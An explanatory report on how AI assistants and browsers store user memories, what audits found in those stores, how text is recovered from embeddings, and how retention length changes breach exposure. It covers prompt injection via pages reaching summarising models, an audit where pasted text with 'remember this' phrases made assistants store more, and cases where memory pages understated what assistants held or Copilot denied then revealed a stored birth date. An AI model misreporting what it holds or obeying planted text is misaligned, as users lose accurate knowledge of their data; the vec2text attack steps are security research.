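# Stored user context in AI tools: breach risk, data minimisation and retention

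## How AI tools store what they learn about a user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and carry out tasks using a large language model, a system that produces text in response to text. Early versions carried nothing over from one conversation to the next, but since 2024 their makers have added memory. ChatGPT now keeps facts from a person's earlier chats, some web browsers keep notes on the pages a person visits, and one feature of ChatGPT's Mac app keeps a running log of what a person does in other programs. These records save users a lot of repetition. They also put in one place a history that nobody held in that form before, so anyone who obtains them can learn a great deal about the user at once. How much depends on how the product builds its records, where it stores them and when it deletes them.

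The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, because its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during a conversation. It works only from the prompt, the full text that the product supplies for one request, which consists of the user's question, the company's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the chat. If an assistant greets a returning user by name, software outside the model saved that name and put it back into the prompt. The memory store is everything an AI tool keeps about a user beyond one session, in any form.

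### The stages of a memory store

AI tools start by recording what the user does within their reach. A chatbot captures the messages the user knowingly sends in its own window. A browser can capture the addresses, titles and text of pages. A desktop agent with the right permissions can capture activity in nearly every program on the computer, including programs whose makers have no dealings with the AI company.

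The raw log is the original record of a user's behaviour, including chat transcripts, screenshots, clicks and pages visited. It is bulky and repetitive, and a model can process only a limited amount of text per request, so most products do not rely on it directly for long.

Some AI tools pass batches of the raw log to a model with instructions to pick out what may matter later. The result is a derived memory, which is a summary, fact or profile that the model writes from the log. The product saves this memory separately, so it can outlive the log. OpenAI's *Memories* describes how Codex, the company's programming agent, uses one model to extract memories from each past thread and another to consolidate them across threads. Codex waits until a thread has been idle for a while, skips short sessions and strips out secrets such as access keys, though OpenAI still advises users to read the memory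 files before sharing them.

Storage takes in the derived memory and puts it where software can find it again. The simplest form is a text file in a folder. A database row does the same job with more order, since the product can attach a date and an account to each item and delete one without touching the rest. The third form is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, which the product stores in order to find similar texts. A separate model computes the list, which commonly runs to hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in nearly the same direction. To compare two lists *a* and *b*, software typically computes the cosine of the angle between them:

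cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they are largely unrelated. A question about dinner can therefore bring up a note about a vegetarian diet even though the two share no words. The product normally stores the text with the numbers, because the model that writes the answer uses the text.

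When a user sends a new request, the tool adds stored information to it, producing a longer prompt. Some products insert the same profile every time, while others search the store and insert only what seems relevant.

The last stage is deletion, which happens when the user requests it or after a set time. By then, the same fact may be in the raw log, a summary, an embedding and a later chat that retrieval copied it into, and deleting one copy does not by itself delete the others.

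### Computer History, from click to prompt

OpenAI's Computer History goes through nearly all of these stages on a single computer. OpenAI launched it in the ChatGPT app for Mac on 13 August 2026 and opened it to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom a week later, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). It is off by default. On company plans, an administrator must allow it before an employee can turn it on, and the user must also turn on memories for it to work, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

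ChatGPT's Computer History feature for Mac captures activity through the macOS accessibility interface, which screen readers use to read the display. It records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. *Dear diary*, a September analysis by the security company Kaspersky, found that the interface also passes on window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser and the names of the buttons a user presses. According to the same analysis, the feature does not capture images themselves. For a video, it records the title, description and site name, and for a folder of photographs, the file names. It records no sound, so a video call leaves only the title of the meeting window unless live captions are on, in which case the feature captures the conversation as text.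 It also leaves out private browsing windows and password fields that show dots. Users can exclude particular apps and sites or limit recording to a list of their own.

The app stores the events in its own area on the Mac, which other programs can open only with the user's permission. Kaspersky cites tests by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal use produced around 3,500 events, about one every two seconds. The app keeps the events for 48 hours at most.

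Within that time, the app sends the events to OpenAI's servers, where a temporary Codex session turns them into summaries, one for roughly every ten minutes of activity. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's stated policy is to discard the events after processing unless the law requires it to keep them. 9to5Mac adds that the company does not use them for training.

MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* describes one of the saved files, which the writer opened while drafting the article. The file covered ten minutes of activity and began with a title, a description and a list of the apps in use. The next paragraph described how "the user" had worked on a named note in the writing program Obsidian, consulted OpenAI's documentation in Safari, exchanged messages with a colleague, whose full name it included, and queued a screenshot for upload. It also recorded that no completed upload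 had appeared by the end of the period. Below that were a list of "important non-obvious context about the user" and a step-by-step account of the same ten minutes. The file was just under 700 words long. At that rate, eight hours of steady work would produce 48 files totalling more than 30,000 words.

The summaries are Markdown files (plain text with light formatting marks) in an ordinary folder on the Mac. They are less protected than the raw events, which are kept in a closed area and disappear within two days. The summaries are unencrypted and stay until the user deletes them. Other programs under the same user account may be able to open them, which matters a good deal if malware gets onto the machine.

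When the user asks what they were working on that morning, the app adds the relevant files to the prompt and sends it to OpenAI. Kaspersky points out that whatever enters a conversation this way then sits on OpenAI's servers under the same rules as the rest of the chat, so using a store on the Mac leaves partial copies elsewhere. Retrieval is also one reason OpenAI warns, as 9to5Mac reports, that the feature increases the risk of prompt injection, where an AI tool wrongly follows text planted in a page, file or message as an instruction. Text from a malicious page can reach the model that writes the summaries, and perhaps later the model that uses them.

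In the settings, a user can delete single entries, clear the last ten minutes, hour or day, or clear everything. The entries from 9 September to 26 October in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list no change to the design since launch.

Computer History replaced Chronicle, an experimental feature of the Codex app that OpenAI had released earlier in 2026. Chronicle took screenshots and sent selected frames to OpenAI's servers, along with text extracted from the images and local file paths. It deleted screenshots after six hours, but only while it was running, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*. Computer History does not capture photographs or charts on the screen, but it keeps its log for up to 48 hours, compared with six for Chronicle's screenshots. Derived memories are still stored as unencrypted Markdown files on the user's computer, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s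 new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* singles out as the thing that did not change.

### ChatGPT's account memory

The memory attached to a ChatGPT account is older and draws mainly on conversations. OpenAI (2026) divides its history into three generations. The first, in 2024, kept saved memories, which were short entries that a user asked for or that ChatGPT selected itself. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, and the third generation, a new version of that process, followed in June 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) describes dreaming as the automatic curation of memories from chat history, and explains that OpenAI made the change because saved entries went stale, and could contradict one another, unless the user tidied them by hand.

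*How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes what the 2025 generation of ChatGPT's memory added to the prompt. The blogger asked ChatGPT to print the text that came before the conversation. It began with a dated list of saved memories, followed by 15 notes on how the user liked answers to look, eight summaries of past topics and 14 facts about the person, such as name, city and profession. Next came about 40 recent conversations, with everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies, and then 17 items of usage data, including the age of the account and the size of the screen. The blogger had expected ChatGPT to search a database of embeddings but found no sign of this. ChatGPT also could not answer three questions about specific chats from about a year earlier, which suggests that it loaded a standing profile instead. Because a model can invent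 text when asked to recite its own prompt, the blogger repeated the exercise on a second account and got the same structure.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the system. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, in the autumn of 2026 ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and, on some plans and in some regions, connected apps such as Gmail. The new version keeps updating a broad summary of what seems relevant, and some users can go back to the older list. The summary is a visible memory, meaning a part of the memory store that the product shows to its user, but OpenAI states that it leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

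ChatGPT stores chats and saved memories separately, so deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, and switching memory off does not delete the chats. Codex keeps its own memories, which the June update did not change. Someone who uses ChatGPT, Codex and Computer History therefore has several stores of data with one company, each with its own contents and controls.

### Browser memories

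A browser sits between the chatbot and the desktop recorder. It covers much of what people read, and nothing they do in other programs.

OpenAI's browser, Atlas, created memories from users' browsing until the company shut it down in August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* explained that the company's servers summarised the pages a user visited, deleted the page contents straight afterwards and deleted the summaries within seven days. The browser memories remained, as sentences recording, for example, that the user was planning a trip to Big Sur and which websites they had consulted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users not to assume that uninstalling the program removes this data.

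Smart Window, an optional mode of Mozilla's Firefox browser, stores what it learns about a user as short statements, such as "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine". According to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, it may draw on up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items at first use, whichever limit comes first, and it updates after 30 new pages, ten new chat messages or a noticeable shift in what the person is looking at. A Mozilla server processes the history and returns the statements, which Firefox stores on the device. Filters are meant to keep out health, finance and legal matters. Weeks of page visits become a handful of lines, whereas Computer History writes hundreds of words to describe ten minutes.

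When the user asks a question, the browser adds any relevant memories to the prompt. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, Mozilla's server forwards the prompt to an outside model, which receives Mozilla's network address instead of the user's. Memories expire after a limited period unless later browsing suggests that they still apply. Clearing the browsing history does not remove them.

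Copilot Journeys, a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser, sorts a user's browsing by task into groups called journeys. It writes a short summary of each page and combines it with page titles, addresses, searches, chats with the Copilot assistant and the time spent on each site. Each journey, such as a half-finished piece of research, comes with a suggested next step. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Journeys*, Edge keeps older journeys and their underlying data for 14 days, and switching the feature off deletes what it has collected.

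### What users gain

The most obvious benefit of stored context is that users repeat themselves less. The MacStories writer compares starting a new Codex thread to *Groundhog Day*, because each one needs the same background again. A record of recent work also lets an assistant act on vague requests. Kaspersky gives the example of asking an assistant to send a reminder to "whoever I was emailing about last week's deliveries". Without memory, the assistant would have to ask who that was.

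Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal evaluations of the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's account memory. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as circumstances change from 52.2% to 75.1%. The last measure covers cases such as a birthday party "next Saturday", which the system should no longer treat as upcoming once Sunday arrives. The 2026 version still fails about one in six tests of factual recall and a quarter of those that involve the passage of time.

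Automation is the newer benefit. Computer History can detect a repeated sequence of steps and offer to turn it into a skill, a saved procedure that the assistant carries out on request. This interested the MacStories writer most, reasoning that people rarely stop in the middle of a task to automate it. The writer had used the tool for only a few hours, though, and had not yet seen how well the skills worked. Automation also tends to require more stored data than conversation does, because a tool can detect a routine only if it has kept a record of several repetitions.

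### On the device or on a server

| Product | Raw log | Derived memory | Where the derived memory sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer History | Clicks, typing and on-screen text, up to 48 hours | A text file for about every ten minutes, until the user deletes it | The user's Mac |
| Chronicle (replaced August 2026) | Screenshots, six hours while running | Text files, until the user deletes them | The user's Mac |
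| ChatGPT account memory | Chats, until the user deletes them | Saved memories and an evolving summary | OpenAI's servers |
| Firefox Smart Window | Browsing history and chats | One-line interests that expire without renewed activity | The user's device |
| Edge Copilot Journeys | Page titles, addresses, searches and chats | Page summaries and task groups, 14 days | Shared across devices through sync, or separate on each device |

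An AI tool can store its memories of a user on the user's own device or on the provider's servers. The safety of memories on a device depends on who can log in to the machine and what other software runs there. Servers hold many people's records together, and their safety depends on the security of the provider and its suppliers. Server storage is more convenient because memories can follow the account from laptop to phone. Firefox's memories cannot yet move between devices.

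"Stored on your device" describes only where the derived memories are kept. Computer History and Smart Window both send the raw material to a server for summarising, and they send memories out again whenever a prompt includes them. Some designs reduce this traffic. Atlas let people with a recent version of macOS summarise pages on the computer itself, and Smart Window lets users connect a model they choose, so that their requests do not pass through Mozilla's server.

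## What the stores contain and how much of it users can see

The harm from a breach depends on what the memory store contains, whether it sits on a laptop or a server, and the contents are hard to determine. Users see only part of what AI tools keep about them, and people cannot read some of the data, chiefly embeddings. The company that runs the tool may also have no list of what one person's store reveals, because the facts are scattered across free text and the summaries its software makes from that text.

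### What ChatGPT saved without being asked

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined real memory entries from regular ChatGPT users. They recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated their chat histories. ChatGPT's saved-memory system wrote entries through an internal tool that left a mark in the exported history, so the researchers could find each entry and the message just before it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

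Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The true share of requested entries is probably somewhat above 4%, because the researchers searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "save" and would have missed requests in other words or another language. Users had typed most of the stored facts themselves, usually to get help with something else.

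The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check each entry against the definitions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. The model labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, which the law protects more strictly. Most often this was health data. More than half of the 65 people had at least one entry containing special-category data, although OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information. The labels are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 73% of the time.

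Legal categories also miss much of what makes these entries intimate. GPT-4o classified 52% of them as describing a state of mind, usually a wish or an intention, and its labels for this category matched the human labels 93% of the time. One such entry recorded a user's fear of failure over major career decisions.

The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 user messages, and ChatGPT saved something from roughly one in eleven. GPT-4o flagged personal data in a further 12,784 messages that had led to no entry, so an intruder who copies the raw log gets far more than one who copies only the derived memories. The memories can also be wrong. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. GPT-4o judged about 9% of entries weakly supported or unsupported by the person's history.

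### The FORGETMENOT audit

Donated entries cannot show whether an assistant keeps more than its memory page displays. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this from outside, using free accounts with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion chatbot Replika.

They invented two people and gave each of them 83 attributes, including name, blood type, income, bankruptcy, drug use and a parent's death. Where they could, they chose rare but plausible values, so that an assistant was unlikely to guess the right answer. They then mentioned these facts to the assistants in everyday conversations about topics such as visas, budgets and health worries, without using words such as "remember".

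To see what the assistants had kept, the researchers deleted the chats but left the saved memory in place. They then opened the product's memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute in turn. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these three checks revealed it. The study used about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, most of them for questioning.

| Product | Attributes stored | Shown on the memory page | Recovered by specific questions |
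|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 71% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 35% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 30% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 49% | 21% | 42% |

ChatGPT stored the most attributes (80.7%) and Claude the fewest (31.3%). Claude still kept every financial attribute, so a product with a low total could still store sensitive information. ChatGPT kept every attribute on finances, difficult life events and harmful habits, and 91% of those on health.

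On average, the memory page showed about half as many attributes as specific questions recovered, a gap of 21.2 percentage points. The gap varied widely between products. Copilot and Gemini displayed nothing in this test, so none of what they stored was visible. ChatGPT's page showed 31.3 percentage points less than the questions recovered. Claude's page and the specific questions each revealed 21 attributes, but the sets differed, and five attributes appeared only in Claude's answers.

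Asking the assistant for a general account of what it has stored is a poor substitute for a full list. The general question recovered fewer attributes than specific questions did, by 19 percentage points. Specific questions to ChatGPT recovered 71% of the attributes at least once, but only 35% of its answers gave the true value. A single denial is therefore weak evidence that a fact isn't stored. In one exchange, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth, then supplied it when the prompt was reworded. Across the five products, requesting a task that needed the fact worked about as well as asking for it outright, with success rates of 24.5% and 23.8%.

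The researchers repeated the exercise with text presented as pasted from an email or document that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this". The user's next message asked for something ordinary, such as a summary. Copilot's stored share rose from 39.8% to 65.1% and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%, while only Replika stored less than before. Claude had kept no identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, after the everyday chats, but it kept half of them after the pasted text. The average gap between the memory page and the specific questions widened to 25.5 points.

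Hidden memories can also reach other people through emails an assistant sends. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write and send emails in sessions that did not contain the invented facts. Over repeated attempts, Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient at least once, and 31.9% of attempts disclosed the attribute being tested. The other four assistants would not finish sending an email on their own, so the test covers only Gemini.

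The study covered only two invented people on free accounts, and the products have kept changing since July. The researchers could not look inside the stores, so they inferred most of the contents from the assistants' answers. This would make the figures too low if an assistant held a fact but refused to give it, and too high if it worked out one attribute from another, such as the state from the postcode. Rare values do little to prevent lucky guesses about gender or marital status, and the researchers describe no control accounts that had never received the facts.

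Using a model as the judge is a smaller concern. GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer disclosed the true value, and it matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 answers. The results could therefore be off by about one percentage point, which matters only for the smallest numbers.

### What remained after deletion

The researchers then deleted everything the products let them delete, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the share of answers to specific questions that revealed the true value. In the "before" columns, the chats were already gone but the saved memory remained.

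| Product | Everyday chats: before | Everyday chats: after | Pasted text: before | Pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% | 21% | 8% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 19% | 5% |

Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion reduces leakage substantially but that all five products still leak. Claude's 0.6% result for everyday chat is within the judge's margin of error, so the evidence that it leaks comes from the 5% result after pasted text. The evidence against ChatGPT is much stronger. Its answers after deletion included one invented person's ulcerative colitis, an estrangement from parents and the approval of a work visa, which a model would not guess by chance. Copilot's controls removed almost nothing in one test and almost everything in the other, so deletion may have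 been slow or may have failed once.

The audit's 48-hour wait is shorter than the deletion delays that providers announce. According to OpenAI, deletions take time to spread through its systems, and the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. When a user stops ChatGPT from drawing on past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT had remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. The audit shows that facts could still reach ChatGPT's answers two days after a user had deleted them, but not that they would still do so after a month. Even if the data is gone by then, an intruder who got in during that month might find it.

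Jarin and colleagues may also have missed a copy. OpenAI's instructions for removing a fact now cover the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The researchers cleared the chats and saved memories but do not mention the summary, which belongs to the version of memory that OpenAI launched in June 2026. If their accounts already had it, the leftover answers could be the result of an incomplete deletion. That would still be a finding about the product, since following the official documentation had not removed everything. It would also affect the comparison with the memory page, because some of what looked like hidden memory may have come from chats that OpenAI had not finished deleting.

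According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, that are unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources the product does not list individually. The sources shown under an answer may also be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" setting makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the original data in place, so it does not reduce what a breach would expose.

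The mismatch predates the 2026 redesign. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) asked ChatGPT what it knew about the writer's personal life, and the answer did not fully match the list of saved memories. According to Joshi, the answer drew on a search of past chats, while the list held only a curated selection.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Some memory stores contain embeddings as well as text. An embedding is a list of numbers, for example 1,536 of them, computed from a text. Recovering the text from its embedding is called embedding inversion. It is possible because an attacker who can use the same embedding model can embed any guess and measure how close the result is to the stolen numbers. A company that keeps only the embeddings might therefore wrongly believe that it no longer holds the text.

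Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied a method called vec2text, which John Morris and colleagues published in 2023, to current commercial models. Let φ be the embedding model and *e* the stolen embedding. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker embeds a large number of ordinary texts with φ and keeps each text with its embedding. Elaasar and Lopes used about 8.8 million short passages from the web.
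2. With these pairs the attacker trains a small language model, the inverter, to write a text when given an embedding. From *e* it produces a first guess, *x*.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and computes the difference *e* − φ(*x*), which gives the direction and size of the error.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, takes *e*, φ(*x*), the difference and the guess itself, and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the cosine similarity between φ(*x*) and *e* stops rising.

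If the hidden text asks about the symptoms of lupus and the first guess asks about its treatment, the difference between their embeddings points from treatment towards symptoms. The corrector has learned from millions of examples how to reword a guess based on such a difference.

With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related prompts word for word, apart from capitalisation and stray spaces. It recovered 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of short pieces of code. With Mistral's embedding model, it recovered 31.6% of health prompts and 18.5% of general instructions. Many of the inexact reconstructions were close in meaning to the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

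All these texts were between 60 and 80 characters long, about one sentence. The health prompts were questions people had typed to a chatbot, not medical records, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and did not measure how often it got names or numbers right. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five high-end graphics processors. An attacker can then use it on every embedding from the same model without retraining.

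*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation because it skips the training for each embedding model. A general language model writes a text word by word, and at each step the method keeps the 30 versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. The model then writes sentences similar to the best result, and the search runs again. On the opening words of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, the method took about 30 seconds per email on one processor. In one of the original emails, the writer was printing something about St. Lucie County and was excited about a picture making money. The reconstruction read "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!"

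GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original email, depending on the embedding model. The test was lenient, because a reconstruction counted as a leak if it conveyed some of the information, and few of the words matched for the model that scored 92%. It is still relevant to a breach, because an intruder does not need the exact wording to learn that somebody has been promoted or is ill.

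Adding random noise to the stored numbers is a common defence, and it stops the standard form of vec2text. The corrector compares a noisy target with a noisy guess. As the guess improves, the true difference shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the corrector ends up mostly following noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) got round this in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* by training another model to remove the noise first, without using any clean embeddings. On one embedding model, this raised a score for word overlap with the original text from 0.58 to 0.77, compared with 0.87 without noise. They tested texts of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and assumed that the attacker knew how much noise the defender had added. An attacker who can embed the same sentence ten times can estimate the amount to within about 1%.

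Storing each number in an embedding less precisely, which databases often do anyway to save space, looks more promising. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original vec2text experiments, largely confirmed them, and found that rounding to 8 bits reduced recovery without harming search quality. However, the study used the attack as released and did not retrain it on rounded numbers, and the noise defence also looked sound until somebody built an attack for it. Recovery got worse as texts got longer, but the attack reconstructed some passwords, even though they have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

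The attacker's access to the embedding model is the condition that matters most in practice. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the published methods and finds that each needs either access to the model or a set of leaked texts paired with their embeddings. A company that keeps its embedding model private therefore has some protection, but one that buys embeddings from a commercial service has much less, because anyone can open an account with the same service. The paper also shows that an outsider can identify a hidden embedding model by sending a search system well-chosen queries and comparing the documents it returns with those that candidate models would return. This method assumes that the documents are public, and those in a personal memory store are not.

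Embedding inversion, which reconstructs text from its embedding, matters less where a product stores the two together, as most do, because an intruder who takes both can read the text. It matters more when the text has been deleted or is stored elsewhere, for example when a supplier holds only the embeddings or when a user deletes a note but its embedding survives. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of how retrieval systems protect their documents, describes work showing that embeddings a database has only marked as deleted can stay in its search index, where an attacker can still invert them until the operator rebuilds the index.

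### Working out what a breach exposed

After a breach, the company has to find out which data the intruder took, whose it was and what harm could follow, and then warn people, often under a legal deadline. In an ordinary customer database, much of this is clear from column headings such as "email address" and "card number". A derived memory is a sentence, and the same table can hold a taste for vegan recipes in one row and a diagnosis in the next, so the headings don't show how sensitive the stolen data is.

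After a breach, the company could have a model sort the stolen entries quickly, but the results of Dash and colleagues suggest the sorting would not be very reliable. GPT-4o matched the human labels on personal data only 73% of the time, and a similar error rate would leave many people with the wrong warning or none. Searching for fixed patterns, such as card or passport numbers, is more accurate but would miss most of what FORGETMENOT found in the stores, where health, relationships and painful events turned up far more readily than official identifiers.

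Copies make the inventory even harder. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a medical restriction to a scheduling assistant. The assistant saves the restriction and later proposes a suitable appointment. By then the restriction may also be in a summary that a future session can read, a revised set of instructions and a reusable skill. Finding every copy requires lineage, a record of which item the software derived from which. Without lineage, a company that knows an intruder took the skills folder cannot tell whose medical details were in it. The company also cannot carry out cascading deletion, which removes a record and everything made from it. The direct evidence that Lin and colleagues found comes from controlled experiments, so it is unclear how well commercial products record lineage.

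Some people who have never used the product are also at risk. The Computer History file that a MacStories writer opened contained a colleague's full name, and the attributes that assistants retained in the FORGETMENOT tests included the names of relatives. The company may be unable to contact these people, and may not realise that they are in the data until someone reads the entries.

Users can do little to fill the gaps, because the memory pages in the audit showed on average less than half of what the assistants had stored. Someone who cleared their memory the day before a breach cannot safely assume that their data wasn't taken. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company should treat stolen embeddings as stolen documents, but a company that believes its embeddings are anonymous may leave them out of its assessment.

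The intruder has an easier job than the company, because exploiting a store doesn't require a complete inventory, and a search for "divorce" or "password" will turn up something useful in minutes. The company's safest course may be to treat every store as sensitive and warn every user. That avoids understating the loss, but users won't know from such a warning whether to call their bank, change a password or prepare for blackmail.

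## How the size and age of a store change the damage from a breach

Deleting old data does little to keep intruders out, but it limits what they can copy once inside. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that attackers exploited a software flaw in 32% of the intrusions and used voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into granting access, in 11%. Neither route depends on how many old chats the company has kept.

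Risk analysts usually measure a threat by its expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do:

expected loss = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance of a breach in a given year and *H* is the harm from it. The retention period, which is how long a company or program keeps a given kind of data before deleting it, mostly affects *H*. A longer period can also raise *p* if the larger store attracts more attackers. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that attackers know they would gain everything an assistant's users had chosen to reveal, but it offers no data on how often attackers choose targets this way. One person's settings could hardly affect *p*, since an attacker would consider all of a provider's accounts together.

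### How much an intruder sees

Suppose a user adds *r* items a day to a store, such as messages or page visits, and the tool deletes each item after *T* days. Once the user has been active for at least *T* days, the store holds *rT* items at any moment. An intruder who gets in finds those items waiting. The dwell time, *D*, is how many days the intruder has access before someone finds and removes them, and in that time the user adds another *rD* items. An intruder who copies often enough to catch each item before its deletion therefore sees about

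*rT* + *rD* = *r*(*T* + *D*)

items in all. The table works this out for a user who adds 40 items a day and an intruder who stays for 20 days.

| Retention period | Items waiting on arrival | Items added during the intrusion | Total seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 80 | 800 | 880 |
| 30 days | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 90 days | 3,600 | 800 | 4,400 |
| 3 years | 43,800 | 800 | 44,600 |

Cutting retention from three years to 90 days, roughly the limit that the OECD piece suggests for chat histories, reduces exposure by 90%. Cutting it from 30 days to two protects only 1,120 more items, and a tool that deleted everything within minutes could still lose 800 to an intruder who watched continuously. When the retention period *T* equals the dwell time *D*, the intruder sees 2*rD* items, so shortening retention further can at best halve the exposure. Faster detection then helps more. With two-day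 retention, finding the intruder after ten days instead of 20 cuts the total from 880 items to 480.

An infostealer, malware that copies passwords, session tokens and chosen files from a computer and sends them to its operator, may finish within minutes. *D* is then close to zero and the exposure is about *rT*, which is 80 items with two-day retention and 43,800 with three-year retention. Short retention therefore works best against the quickest thefts. It also hinders an intruder who stays, because with two-day retention they have to return at least every two days to get everything, and each visit is a chance for somebody to notice.

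Twenty days is a realistic length for an intrusion into a company. Kutscher reports a global median dwell time of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days by hiding on network equipment that security software rarely covers. Even a two-day log exposes 4,960 items over a dwell time of 122 days and 16,080 over 400 days. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that called in investigators, so they may not hold for a personal laptop.

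The BRICKSTORM cases also show that deleting too much can make a breach harder to investigate. Many organisations kept their security logs for the standard 90 days, so they had no record of how an intruder had got in a year earlier. Kutscher advises keeping these logs, which record who connected to what, for longer. A company can delete a file after a month and still keep the list of which accounts opened it for two years. Without that list, it can't tell users what an intruder read.

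The risk to a single message also depends on *T* + *D*. An intruder can copy the message if they are already inside when the user writes it or if they break in before the tool deletes it, so any break-in that starts within a window of *T* + *D* days puts it at risk. If a provider suffers such a breach on average once in 100 years, a message kept for three years has about a 3% chance of being exposed, and one kept for two days about 0.06%. If the larger store attracted enough attackers to make a breach twice as likely, the expected loss would double, whereas the longer retention multiplies the number of exposed items by about 50.

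### Summaries that outlive the log

Many AI tools delete the raw log quickly but keep the derived memories. Suppose the tool in the example writes one summary for every 20 items and never deletes any. It writes two a day, which makes 2,190 after three years, and it adds 40 more while the intruder is inside. The two-day limit on the raw log cuts the exposed raw items by 98%, but the intruder also gets summaries covering all three years. The summaries may well be more useful to the intruder than the raw items, since a model has already picked out what seemed important. If the tool deleted summaries after 30 days, the intruder would get about 100 of them.

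Computer History works much like this example. At 48 summary files for an eight-hour day, a year of 250 working days produces 12,000.

Looking up an old fact can also restart its retention period. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the developer may log whatever a chatbot retrieves, including in steps that the user never sees. A diagnosis that someone mentioned once, three years ago, can therefore reappear in the logs each time the assistant retrieves it. If that happens at least every 30 days, the logs will always contain the diagnosis, even with a 30-day limit on chats.

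People may use these tools for longer than the assumed three years. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "AI systems that get to know you over your life" (Ireri, 2025, *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*).

### Why damage can grow faster than volume

The calculation so far treats every item as equally harmful, but items can also do harm in combination. A calendar entry for a clinic or a question about a drug's side effects reveals little alone, but together they may point to an illness. The number of pairs among *n* items is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That is about 387,000 pairs for 880 items and about 995 million for 44,600 items, so 51 times as many items make roughly 2,570 times as many pairs. Nearly all of these pairs reveal nothing, and damage grows far more slowly than their number, but a longer record is more likely to contain harmless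 facts that do harm together.

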